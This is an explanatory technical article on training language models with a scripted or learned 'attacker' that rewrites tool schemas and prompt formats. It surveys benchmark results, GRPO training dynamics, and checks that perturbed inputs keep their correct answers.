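# Training a model against an attacker that changes its input format

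## What is an input-format change, and how much can it harm a model?

An input-format change alters how information is presented to a machine-learning model without changing the correct answer or action. For example, a field called "city" might be renamed "location", or a list of options might be labeled with numbers instead of letters. Large language models now take much of their input in structured form, as records, prompt templates or descriptions of software tools, and a model that handles one format well can fail on another. One remedy is to keep changing the format during training.

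A home thermostat makes a convenient example. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, start from a tool that sets one and rewrite it in many equivalent ways. Under three of their versions, a request to heat the upstairs to 21 degrees calls for the following:

```
set_thermostat(zone="upstairs", mode="heat", temperature=21)

set_thermostat_mode_heat(zone="upstairs", temperature=21)

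execute(operation="set_thermostat",
        set_thermostat::zone="upstairs",
        set_thermostat::mode="heat",
        set_thermostat::temperature=21)
```

The second version puts the mode in the tool's name instead of its arguments. In the third, one tool called "execute" replaces every heating function in the house, and the old function name appears only as an argument value. A short program can translate all three versions into the same instruction to the same device. They differ in their tool schema, which is the names, descriptions and argument structure through which a model learns what tools it can call.

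### Form and content

Researchers judge whether two inputs mean the same thing by looking at the answer. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a rewrite as meaning-preserving when the expected answer doesn't change and no information needed to reach it is lost. For tools, the equivalent check compares actions. Liu, Tan and colleagues ran the correct calls for each task through every rewritten schema and confirmed that they still produced the original actions. About 50,000 such checks exposed three bugs before the evaluation began and none afterwards.

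The meaning of a tool call can also change while its form stays the same. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) documents a case in GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools. If a call to create a repository gives only a name, the new repository is public under version 1.3.0 and private under version 1.4.0. A model should not be trained to ignore this kind of change.

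Some experiments mix changes of format with changes of content, so their averages reveal little about the effect of format. In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested fifteen alterations on four older models. GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied argument values that strayed from the task in 19% of cases when the researchers switched the field names in tool results to camel case, 21% when they reordered the parameter descriptions, and 46% when they put the wrong data types in the documentation. The wrong data types are a change of content, and a model that follows them will make errors however robust it is to changes of format.

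Most input-format changes come from ordinary maintenance. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, mention registries that combine tools from different servers, providers that revise their schemas, and users who misspell their requests. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) deals with a tool already in service whose interface changes while its meaning stays the same. Prompt templates vary too, since every benchmark, toolkit and vendor has its own.

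Tools on MCP servers change quickly. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 9,273 historical versions of 515 MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and removed another 22.1%. After five rounds of simulated updates of this kind, task completion scores fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only about 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Real updates add functions as well as rewording them, so these losses are a rough upper bound on the harm from format changes alone.

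### Why anyone would want an attacker

The downstream model is the model that receives the changed input and then answers or acts. The attacker is the program or second model that changes the input during training. The word "attacker" comes from adversarial training, in which a model is trained on inputs chosen to make it fail, and it need not refer to a malicious person.

A model can learn to use tools through supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Both change its policy, which is the probability it gives to each possible action for a given input. Supervised fine-tuning shifts the policy towards demonstrations of correct behaviour. Reinforcement learning lets the model act, scores the result with a number called the reward, and makes high-scoring actions more likely.

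Neither method accounts for why an action was correct. Tajdini and colleagues point out that on a fixed interface, a policy that reads the tool descriptions makes the same calls and earns the same reward as one that relies on a tool's familiar name or its position in the list. Training therefore doesn't favor either, even though a policy that relies on the name fails once somebody renames the tool. If an attacker renames the tool during training, that policy earns less than the one that reads descriptions, and training can correct it. This argument doesn't depend on hostile changes, though they do exist. For example, a seller can reword a tool's description so that agents pick that tool over an equivalent one.

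### From punctuation to unreadable answers

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much a model's accuracy changes when only the prompt's layout changes. They wrote a grammar of formats in which each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Equivalent formats have the same descriptors and structure but can differ in separators, spacing, capitalization and item numbering. For each of 53 tasks, they sampled ten formats and calculated the difference in accuracy between the best and the worst.

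The median difference between formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. When the researchers widened the search to 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median difference of 6.4 points and reached 56 on its worst task. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt, and instruction tuning. There was no good format to recommend, because the formats that suited one model often did not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points, changing the format gave the other model a lead of at least two points about 14% of the time.

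These models are long out of date, and the 76 points are an extreme case; the median is a better guide to an ordinary task. There is also a question about what such numbers measure. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, put it to four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, using seven question-answering tasks and five "wrappers", the templates that surround a question and prescribe the form of the answer. With 200 questions per task and five runs each, that came to 140,000 outputs. The index for model *m* on task *t* is the range of its accuracy *A* over wrappers *f*:

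FSI(m, t) = max over f of A(m, t, f) − min over f of A(m, t, f)

Averaged over tasks, it was 0.024 for Qwen-2.5-72B, 0.221 for Mistral-7B, 0.554 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.763 for Phi-4. Much of this thirtyfold difference arose because Mehta's scoring program marked an answer wrong whenever it could not extract one. Under the wrapper that required a bare JSON object, a standard machine-readable record, Phi-4 opened with a code fence in 85.3% of its outputs. The program could read 2.8% of them, and accuracy was 0.7%. Over all 140 combinations of model, task and wrapper, accuracy and readability had a correlation of 0.825, and readability still predicted accuracy strongly after a regression controlled for model, task and wrapper.

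So Phi-4's score is very weak evidence about whether JSON makes it worse at answering questions. The score does show that software expecting clean JSON from Phi-4 would break, which is a real failure but needs a different fix. Mehta's wrappers also change the output the model must produce. One wrapper asked for reasoning before the answer, but the output limit of 24 tokens left little room for it. Some wrappers raised accuracy even where readability was already high, so the scoring program cannot explain all the changes in accuracy.

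Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most reported prompt sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models on twelve paraphrased templates. On one science benchmark, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates when they scored it by comparing the likelihoods of the answer options, and 0.005 when another language model judged whether the written answer was right. Sclar and colleagues also ranked options by likelihood in their main results, so the scoring method may account for an unknown share of the large gaps they found.

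I would not conclude that the problem was imaginary, though, and the human check by Hua and colleagues is the reason.

Annotators who marked the answers by hand reached the same verdict under all twelve templates for 73% of questions, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest benchmark. For the rest, at least one rewording flipped the verdict. An average score can hide these flips because those in opposite directions cancel out.

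### One set of actions, 32 tool schemas

Tool calls allow a firmer test, because the environment executes them and researchers can compare the final actions directly. Liu, Tan and colleagues built twelve simulated domains, including home heating, car navigation and calendars, with 168 operations and 2,748 requests averaging 2.8 actions each. A model succeeds only if it executes exactly the right actions. When a call violates the schema, the environment returns an error and the model can try again.

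Nine operators generate the alternative schemas. Two regroup the tools by merging or splitting them. Four rewrite a tool in place by nesting its arguments, renaming it, stripping its descriptions or reordering its arguments. The last three spread one action over several dependent calls. The researchers ran nine open-weight models on all 32 schemas and two closed models on thirteen of them. Success rates ranged from 0% to 97%. Some of that range reflects differences between models, but success also varies widely within single models. Gemma-4-12B, for example, succeeds on 79% of requests with the original schema and on none when each domain's tools are merged into one.

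Qwen3-4B, a small model of an earlier generation, gives a fair picture of where the damage lies.

| Schema | What happens to the thermostat tool | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One tool with three arguments | 77% |
| Reordered arguments | Temperature comes first | 78% |
| No descriptions | Only names and types remain | 78% |
| Nested arguments | The arguments sit inside one object | 77% |
| Fully split | The mode moves into the tool's name | 76% |
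| Fully merged | One tool covers the whole domain | 36% |
| Reference resolution | A first call turns the zone into a handle | 77% |
| Transaction | Separate calls open, fill in and commit the action | 28% |
| Schema discovery | A first call fetches the argument names | 7% |

Across the nine open-weight models, removing descriptions, nesting and reordering each changed success by at most four points. Fully merging the tools lowered success by a median of 19 points.

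Renaming tools does little harm to most models because both the name and the description in the schema indicate what a tool does. A model can still use the description if an opaque code replaces the name, or the name if the description is removed. Opaque names halved Qwen2.5-7B's success rate, from 54% to 27%, but lowered every other model's by at most three percentage points.

Models rely more heavily on choosing an action by calling the tool of that name, and merging tools removes that option. The model must now specify the action in an argument, but many models keep calling the old name. Liu, Tan and colleagues tested this by executing each invalid call as the action it evidently stood for. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had scored only 7% on the merged schema, gained 69 points, recovering almost everything it had lost. It had picked the right actions but written them in the wrong form. Which functions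 share a tool also matters. With the number of merged tools fixed at twelve, seven of eight models scored 6 to 46 points higher when related functions were grouped together than when functions were grouped at random.

Models fail on multi-call protocols for another reason. The transaction version of the thermostat needs five calls, and the model must carry an identifier from the first to the last. Qwen3-4B follows this protocol 97% of the time on an isolated instruction, yet finishes only 28% of full requests. It can follow the rule but loses track when there are several actions to complete. The reference-resolution row shows that an extra call is not harmful in itself. Still, a five-call protocol plainly takes more work than a one-call tool, so it seems fairer to attribute part of this loss to added difficulty than to attribute it all to format.

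The pattern held when the researchers rewrote the tools of existing benchmarks. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, full merging lowered the newer Qwen3.5-27B's score from 73% to about 6%, while reordering arguments lowered it by one point. Stripping descriptions was harmless in the simulated domains but lowered the leaderboard score by 23 points, because the leaderboard's tools depend on their descriptions. The test software dropped invalid calls without an error message, so the model had no chance to correct itself, which probably exaggerates the losses.

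### What the newest models absorb

Recent models cope with many surface changes. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. Average success was 97.9% on unaltered tasks, 93.0% with changed tool names and 92.7% with vaguer descriptions. It fell to 45.5% when tool results were corrupted or incomplete, but this changes the content of the input, not just its surface.

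Romanou and colleagues found more uneven results on multiple-choice questions. Padding the prompt with stray spaces, quotation marks or line breaks lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by about 22 points at worst, compared with 2 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1 for GPT-5. Typos and spacing errors inside the text still lowered Claude's score by 6 points and GPT-5's by 9, close to Llama's drop of 9. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 now have several successors, so the exact figures will have changed.

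Larger changes to the interface still harm newer models, but which changes do the most harm varies by model. When Liu, Tan and colleagues merged the tools in the simulated domains into one, Qwen3.5-27B lost one point if the merged tool had a separate labelled field for every argument, and 64 points if it took its arguments in one shared object. Gemma-4-12B failed completely with the labelled fields but lost only three points when each function had its own argument object. The scores of the two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, each varied by 32 points across equivalent schemas. Both did worst with schemas that presented all 168 functions at once, and comparatively well with the multi-call protocols that most open models fail to handle. An attacker designed around one model's weaknesses may therefore miss the weaknesses of another.

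## How does an attacker turn format changes into a training signal?

The attacker changes the question but leaves the answer key alone. The designer knows the right answer before the change, so a program can score the downstream model on the changed input without anyone labelling new data. For the thermostat request, one training step runs as follows:

1. The training program draws a clean example, which consists of the request, the original tool schema and the correct action (heat the upstairs to 21 degrees).
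2. The attacker picks a format change, such as merging all the heating tools into one called "execute", and applies it.
3. A validity check tests whether the original action is still correct and still possible. If not, the program discards the change and draws another, or uses the original format.
4. The downstream model reads the request with the changed schema and writes a call.
5. An adapter translates the call back into the original schema and compares it with the correct action. The comparison gives the reward.
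6. The training algorithm updates the downstream model to make high-reward calls more likely.

The update uses only the changed input, the model's output and the reward. It doesn't depend on how the attacker made the change, so the attacker can be a ten-line script or another language model.

Designers can also run the first three steps in advance. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took an existing training set of about 4,000 tool-use examples and replaced each with an altered version, spreading the alterations evenly across sixteen types. They left the training code unchanged. This approach requires few resources, but an attacker that finishes before training starts cannot respond to the model's progress. It also cannot produce runtime failures such as timeouts, which occur only after the model has acted.

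Supervised fine-tuning uses demonstrations instead of a reward, so the designer has to convert each demonstration along with its input. If the new schema offers only "execute", a demonstration that calls "set_thermostat" teaches the model to make an invalid call. Liu, Tan and colleagues therefore translated the correct calls into each training schema and replayed them to confirm that the environment accepted them.

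With reinforcement learning, the designer must decide how the environment handles a call that breaks the new schema but has an obvious meaning. Liu, Tan and colleagues tried three options while training Qwen3-4B on the transaction protocol, where setting the thermostat takes five calls. The environment rejected such calls with an explanation, rejected them without one, or executed what the model evidently meant. Success on the transaction protocol rose from 28% to between 74% and 76% with all three. On schema discovery, a protocol absent from this training, the model reached 49% with either kind of rejection but only 8% without rejections. Liu, Tan and colleagues conclude that rejection drives the learning. However, they ran each setting only once. Rejection also cannot be the whole explanation, because a fourth run that kept the rejections but gave no partial credit reached only 11%.

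### The average and the worst case

The loop leaves open which change the attacker should pick. Let *x* be an example from the training distribution *D*, τ a format change, and τ(*x*) the changed input. The downstream model has parameters θ, and *s*(θ, *x*, τ) is its expected reward on τ(*x*). If the attacker samples changes from a fixed distribution *P*, training pursues the average objective:

maximise over θ:  E over x ~ D, τ ~ P of [ s(θ, x, τ) ]

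If it always picks the most damaging change from an allowed set *T*(*x*), training pursues the worst-case objective:

maximise over θ:  E over x ~ D of [ min over τ in T(x) of s(θ, x, τ) ]

*Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines both an average and a worst case for models that answer questions about images. The average is over a few prompt templates, a form of domain randomisation, which means training on conditions sampled from a range the designer has chosen. The worst case is over probability distributions of changes instead of single changes. The worst-case value is the same either way, because a weighted average of success rates is never below the lowest of them.

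The second formula takes the minimum before averaging over examples, so the worst change can differ from one example to the next. If a model fails half its tasks under one layout and the other half under a second, it scores 50% on each layout, but its worst-case score is zero. The flipped verdicts that Hua, Tang and colleagues found under rewording also lower this score, even where they cancel out in an average.

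A small example shows how the two objectives allocate training episodes across formats. Suppose that, on every task, a model succeeds 90% of the time in format A, 80% in B and 30% in C, and that there is time for 300 training episodes. The last column adds a compromise in which the attacker samples each format in proportion to its failure rate.

| Format | Success rate | Uniform sampling | Worst-case attacker | Sampling by failure rate |
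|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 10 failures in 100 | No episodes | 3 failures in 30 |
| B | 0.80 | 20 failures in 100 | No episodes | 12 failures in 60 |
| C | 0.30 | 70 failures in 100 | 210 failures in 300 | 147 failures in 210 |
| Total | | 100 failures | 210 failures | 162 failures |

The worst-case attacker produces twice as many failures as uniform sampling, all of them in C, the format the model handles worst. The model gets no practice on A or B. If it gets worse at A, the attacker will switch to A only once the model does worse on A than on C.

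An update can also improve the worst case while lowering the average. Suppose it raises the score on format C from 0.30 to 0.50 and lowers the score on format A from 0.90 to 0.60. The worst case rises from 0.30 to 0.50, but the average across the three formats falls from 0.67 to 0.63. The average is the sensible target if users meet the formats in roughly the sampled proportions. But a customer whose supplier has moved permanently to format C will prefer the updated model.

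Worst-case training also takes more computation, because the attacker has to find the worst change before the model can train on it. Making eight attempts on each of 32 schemas takes 256 attempts per request, compared with eight for a random draw. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, prefer random disturbances partly because they avoid this search. They disturb the network inside an agent rather than its input, but their definition of robustness also applies to format changes. It allows performance to fall more than ε below its average with a probability of at most β. In the example, C lies 0.37 below the average, so with ε = 0.2 and uniform sampling the model meets the definition only if β is at least one third. A model that scored 0.30 on all three formats would meet it even with β = 0, so the definition needs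 to be paired with a measure of success.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) addresses attacks on a model's internal representations. A plain average gives little weight to rare examples with a high loss, so the method minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions close to the observed one. This gives hard examples more weight while still counting easy ones. Sampling by failure rate has a similar effect in the table.

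### Why an attacker can win too often

Counting failures overstates what a model can learn from them. Much current training uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same input. The model makes a group of *G* attempts, and GRPO converts each reward *r* into an advantage *A*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

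Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58.

When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then has no effect on the model, although it took as much computing time as any other. The same happens when all eight succeed. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes this problem for tool calls in particular. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the share of groups with mixed outcomes is

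1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With groups of eight, this comes to 0.57 for format A, 0.83 for B and 0.94 for C. Uniform sampling therefore yields about 78 useful groups in every hundred. The worst-case attacker uses only C and yields 94, so it is better for GRPO here. But if we add a format D on which the model succeeds 2% of the time, the worst-case attacker switches to D and only 15 groups in a hundred are useful. If the attacker always won, GRPO would have no training signal at all.

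The few useful groups are also less reliable. At a success rate of 2%, about 93% of them contain exactly one success. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that a success has an advantage of √(failures/successes), which is 2.65 for a single success among eight attempts and 1 when half succeed. GRPO therefore gives a single success a large weight whether it is a lucky guess or a sound answer.

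Koyluoglu (2026) proves in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the sum of the absolute advantages in a group with both successes and failures is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards. The total signal from a group is therefore largest when half the attempts succeed. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) reaches the same optimum by analysing the size of the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update.

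Before any training, Qwen3-1.7B either succeeded on all eight attempts or failed on all eight for 51.4% of 37,970 mathematics problems. Koyluoglu therefore calculates that uniform sampling uses about half its computation on groups that provide no training signal. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of problems on which every attempt failed had a correlation of −0.86 with relative performance across training checkpoints. This correlation is weak evidence of harm, since a worse model will fail more problems anyway.

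Koyluoglu addresses this by predicting which problems will give mixed outcomes. The method sorts problems into nine bins by how often the untrained model solved them, keeps a running estimate of the spread of rewards in each bin, and draws mostly from bins where the spread is high. The estimate for a neglected bin becomes less certain over time, so the method eventually samples that bin again. Training this way raised accuracy from 37.5% to 42.9%, while uniform sampling raised it to 41.6%. A rival method, which generates attempts and then discards the unmixed groups, needed 2.1 times as many attempts to match Koyluoglu's. The experiments used mathematics problems in a single format, but an attacker could use kinds of format change as the bins.

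Designers can put the same preference into a learned attacker's reward. Koyluoglu cites Absolute Zero, a system in which one model both sets and solves problems. The model's reward for setting a problem is one minus its own success rate at solving it, or zero if it never succeeds. In reinforcement learning for control, *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker's strength so that the agent can always obtain part of the reward.

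A more detailed reward can also provide a training signal when every attempt in a group fails. Tang and colleagues point out that the usual score multiplies two checks, whether the program can read the answer in the required format and whether the answer is correct, so unreadable and wrong answers both earn zero. With this score, GRPO would treat the answers that Phi-4's code fences made unreadable in Mehta's test the same as wrong answers. Tang and colleagues instead give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong but readable one and −1 for an unreadable one, plus a small bonus for closeness in meaning. A group with four unreadable answers and four wrong but readable ones then has mixed rewards, and the model learns at least to write readable answers. Their experiments do not establish that this reward is needed on top of training with several templates.

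### Checking that the answer still holds

The method works only if the original answer is still right after the format changes. Rule-based changes offer the best assurance of this, because a program that renames, nests or reorders arguments can also reverse those changes. The program that Liu, Tan and colleagues use for this accepts more than one way of reaching the same action, since a model may fill in the fields of a transaction in any order.

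Even simple rules need testing. The 50,000 execution checks compared both the actions and the final state of the environment, and they exposed three bugs, all mistakes in implementing the rules.

An execution check can confirm that the right action is still possible, but not that the model has enough information to choose it. For example, two tools named "lock_door" and "unlock_door" might each take the name of a door. Most models can tell them apart by either their names or their descriptions. If an attacker replaces the names with opaque codes and removes the descriptions, the correct call still runs, but the model can only guess which code locks the door. GRPO would then reinforce lucky guesses. A designer could require that a strong model solve the task at least once under the changed schema, though this would also exclude some changes that are valid but hard.

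A paraphrase can't be mechanically reversed to recover the original text, so it needs a different kind of check. When Liu, Tan and colleagues had a language model rewrite their requests in a more natural style, they tested whether the values in the correct call could still be recovered from the new text. In 49 of 2,748 cases, too few values could be recovered, so they kept the original wording. This kind of check catches a paraphrase that drops a value, such as a temperature, but would miss one that reverses the request by adding "don't".

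Romanou and colleagues warn that deliberate typos, made by misspelling, splitting or merging words, sometimes change the meaning by accident. When Zhou and colleagues used language models to add typos, stronger models tended to correct the typos silently or refuse to add them, so the team used the older GPT-4o-mini.

Many researchers use a language model to judge whether the meaning is preserved. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests for reworded factual claims: a similarity score above a threshold, a yes-or-no check that the central assertion is unchanged, and a check that the text reads coherently. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes a stricter filter that keeps a paraphrase only if all the judges agree. Human annotators agreed with the filter in more than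 92% of cases on each of four datasets.

How often paraphrases preserve the original meaning depends heavily on the model that writes them. For *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), researchers checked 50 paraphrases from each of three models by hand. GPT-OSS 20B preserved the meaning in 96% of its paraphrases, Qwen3 4B in 78% and Gemma 3 27B in 62%. Nearly all the paraphrases were fluent, including those that changed the meaning.

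An attacker that keeps only the paraphrases a model fails on raises these error rates. Suppose that 4% of paraphrases change the correct answer, and that the downstream model fails on 10% of the valid ones. On the invalid ones, a model that reads carefully will nearly always give the new correct answer, which the program marks wrong against the old key. Of every 1,000 paraphrases, 96 then count as failures because the model erred and about 40 because the paraphrase was invalid. Invalid paraphrases therefore make up about 29% of what the attacker keeps, up from 4%. If 38% of all paraphrases were invalid, that share would reach 86%.

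A judge that does well on ordinary paraphrases may do poorly on those an attacker has selected. *SPARTA* (2025) provides some evidence of this for text prompts that tell a model which object to outline in an image. The researchers annotated 310 pairs of original and adversarial prompts by hand and compared their verdicts with those of a language-model judge. Most of the judge's errors were on pairs it had given its top score, and its main weakness was accepting prompts that were not true paraphrases.

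### Limits on the size of a change

Another approach lets the attacker change anything, but only by a small amount. Tang and colleagues do this in embedding space, where a prompt is a list of numbers that the attacker can shift. They acknowledge that a shifted list may not correspond to any prompt a person could write. Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing also works on internal representations, and it limits the change in meaning by including a Lagrangian constraint in the attacker's objective.

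The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much it changes the meaning. Changing "on" to "off" in a request takes two or three keystrokes and reverses it, while a complete rewording may leave its meaning intact. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the consequences for classifiers of handwritten digits. They turned a "3" into what people read as a "5" by altering 20 pixels, and models trained to withstand changes of that size still classified it as a "3".

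One of these classifiers had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change within a set limit could alter its answer. Tramèr and colleagues then made images within that limit that were meant to look like a different digit to people. The classifier agreed with human labels on 60% of the images made by an algorithm and on 12% of those made by hand, which is no better than chance. The guarantee held, but on many of these images the classifier kept its original answer when the correct one had changed.

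Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance measure, one that always places inputs with the same meaning closer together than inputs with different meanings, is as hard to build as a classifier that solves the task. Anyone who had such a measure could classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled example. The proof doesn't rule out useful approximations, and it doesn't affect rule-based changes, which are valid because of how the program constructs them.

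### What the model learns from an invalid change

Suppose a paraphrasing attacker rewrites the description of the thermostat's temperature argument from "target temperature" to "target temperature in degrees Fahrenheit". The request still asks for 21 degrees Celsius, so the correct value is now 70, but the answer key still has 21. An execution check will pass, because running the call doesn't use the description.

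Suppose the model notices the unit in six of eight attempts and writes 70, but overlooks it in the other two and writes 21. The program gives the six correct attempts a reward of 0 and the two wrong ones 1. By the earlier calculation, the wrong attempts have an advantage of +1.73 and the correct ones −0.58, so the update makes the model more likely to ignore the unit. In the terms *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses for faulty rewards, this one change has produced six false negatives and two false positives.

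A model that always converts the temperature would be safe from this, because all eight attempts would fail, so GRPO would make no update. The damage is to distinctions that the model draws only some of the time, which are the ones it most needs to practise.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) measured the effect of wrong answer keys on a larger scale. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and replaced correct answers with wrong ones that a model had generated. Accuracy was 1.5% lower than with clean data when 10% of the answers were wrong, and 9.8% lower when all of them were. Earlier studies had reported much greater tolerance of wrong answers, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in those studies were right. At 50% wrong answers, several modified versions of GRPO did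 about as well as the ordinary one.

These errors came from faulty answer keys, not format changes, so the percentages may not carry over. They still suggest that invalid changes do little harm if they are rare, but an attacker that seeks out failures will not keep them rare. The problem would not show up in the training curve either. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model earned 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on the clean data, because the wrong answers matched mistakes it already tended to make. The thermostat model's reward would also go up as it stopped reading units.

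A model can also stop reading version labels even when every individual change is valid. If an attacker scrambles the labels throughout training, but only on tasks where the version makes no difference, a model that ignores them gets the same reward as one that reads them. The reward then does nothing to reinforce reading the labels. The loss appears only when the version matters, as with the GitHub tool that creates a public repository under one version and a private one under the next.

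Instructions about the form of the answer are a common case of format that carries meaning. Tang and colleagues consider a model that always puts its answer in a box. If every training template asks for a box, this model earns the same training reward as one that reads and follows the instruction. But if 20% of the prompts in later use ask for another form, and rewards run from 0 to 1, its average reward can be up to 0.2 lower than that of the model that follows instructions. Their method therefore trains the model to give the same answer across templates, written in the form each template requests.

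The thermostat designer could similarly include some schemas that deliberately use Fahrenheit, with 70 as the correct value. The model would then practise on changes that should alter its call as well as changes that should not, and it could no longer earn full reward by ignoring the description.

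## How is a scripted attacker used, and what has it achieved?

A scripted attacker draws its format changes from a list or set of rules that the designer fixes before training. This is a form of domain randomisation, a method from robotics. Engineers train robots in simulators that never match the real world exactly, so they vary the simulator's textures, masses, friction and sensor noise over a wide range, hoping that the range will include real conditions. Zhou and colleagues apply the method to agents that use tools, replacing sensor noise with typos and visual clutter with distracting tools.

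The script sets the distribution *P* in the average objective. Suppose the designer leaves a share *c* of the training examples unchanged and gives each kind of change *k* a weight *w*ₖ. The attacker then samples from

P(τ) = c · [no change] + (1 − c) · Σₖ wₖ Pₖ(τ)

where Pₖ is the distribution of changes within kind *k*. With *c* = 0.5 and equal weights for renaming and merging, half of the thermostat requests come with the original tool, a quarter with a renamed tool and a quarter with the merged tool "execute". These weights stay fixed throughout training, though some robotics systems widen the range as the robot improves, which goes part of the way towards a learned attacker.

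### One format or nine

Developers of language models disagree about whether to vary the format. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes training on nine combinations of formats. Tool definitions appeared in XML 40% of the time, in Markdown 40% and in JSON 20%. Tool calls had their own set of three formats, with XML used half the time. The aim was for the model to learn what tools do instead of memorising one syntax.

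*ACLArena* (2026) does the opposite and converts every dataset to a single tool-call template. Its developers expected several syntaxes for the same operation to fragment the training signal and hinder transfer between tasks. A single template also makes the output easier to parse.

The choice depends partly on who controls the software around the model. A company that runs its own agent can keep one template, but a company that releases a model for others to use cannot. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives some evidence of the risk. Qwen Team trained coding models on transcripts from several agent frameworks, the programs that supply a model with prompts and tools, and found that skills learned in one framework did not carry over strongly to the others. However, frameworks differ in more than format, so this does not show how much a change of syntax alone would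 reduce performance.

### Twenty-two disturbances

To find out which changes matter, Zhou and colleagues took 199 single-turn tasks from five existing benchmarks and disturbed them in 22 ways. They based each type of disturbance on a bug report from real agent software or on published measurements. They grouped the types by what they affect: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, the metadata it uses to choose between tools, and what happens when a tool runs.

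| Group | Types | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording (observation) | 4 | Typos, or a paraphrased tool description | Under 5 points |
| Distractor tools (action) | 6 | A second tool with the same name but the wrong arguments | 10 to 20 points |
| Cost and speed metadata (reward) | 6 | A near-identical tool that its description marks as cheaper | About 40 points |
| Runtime errors (transition) | 6 | The first call returns a timeout | About 30 points |

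The losses come from 21 models, most of them open-weight with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models did better on clean tasks but were not reliably more robust. For example, the 32-billion-parameter version of LoopTool lost 51 points on metadata and 40 on runtime errors, while the 8-billion-parameter version lost 43 and 30.

Strictly speaking, only the wording group consists of format changes, and it did the least damage. The metadata types can change which tool is correct. In one task, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the agent starts with a tool called "country_info.capital". The altered version adds a tool called "cou_info.cap" and makes it the correct one, which the agent can learn only from the description. These types therefore test whether a model reads descriptions instead of relying on names.

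The comparison between groups is a little uneven. One of the five benchmarks, with 51 of the 199 tasks, has no distractor or metadata versions, but its tasks still count towards the clean score used to calculate those losses. Differences in difficulty between the benchmarks may therefore account for a few points.

### What randomised training changed

Zhou and colleagues altered the training set of ToolRL, a public recipe for teaching tool use with GRPO, and used it to train Qwen2.5-3B. They trained one version, ToolRL-DR-Full, only on altered examples. For a second, ToolRL-DR-Mixed, they kept about half of the examples clean. In both, the altered examples came evenly from the 16 types other than runtime errors.

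The attacker drew evenly across types, so each group's share of the altered examples depended on how many types the designer had listed for it. With four wording types, six distractor types and six metadata types, a quarter of the altered examples had changed wording, and three eighths came from each of the other two groups.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for the untrained model and three trained ones.

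| Test | Untrained | ToolRL, clean data | Half altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks | 60.8 | 63.8 | 65.8 | 64.3 |
| Wording | 59.4 | 61.8 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Distractor tools | 41.3 | 49.5 | 50.6 | 49.6 |
| Cost and speed metadata | 16.2 | 18.8 | 29.5 | 31.2 |
| Runtime errors | 37.1 | 32.3 | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| All disturbed tasks | 39.0 | 40.4 | 46.1 | 46.3 |

Training on altered examples raised accuracy on disturbed tasks from 40.4% to 46.3%, close to the 47.0% of a tool-use model with 14 billion parameters. Accuracy on clean tasks did not fall. On the 3,522 disturbed tasks, the model trained on fully altered examples gave about 206 more correct answers than the one trained on clean examples. About 106 of these were on runtime errors, 86 on metadata, and the remaining 14 on wording and distractors combined.

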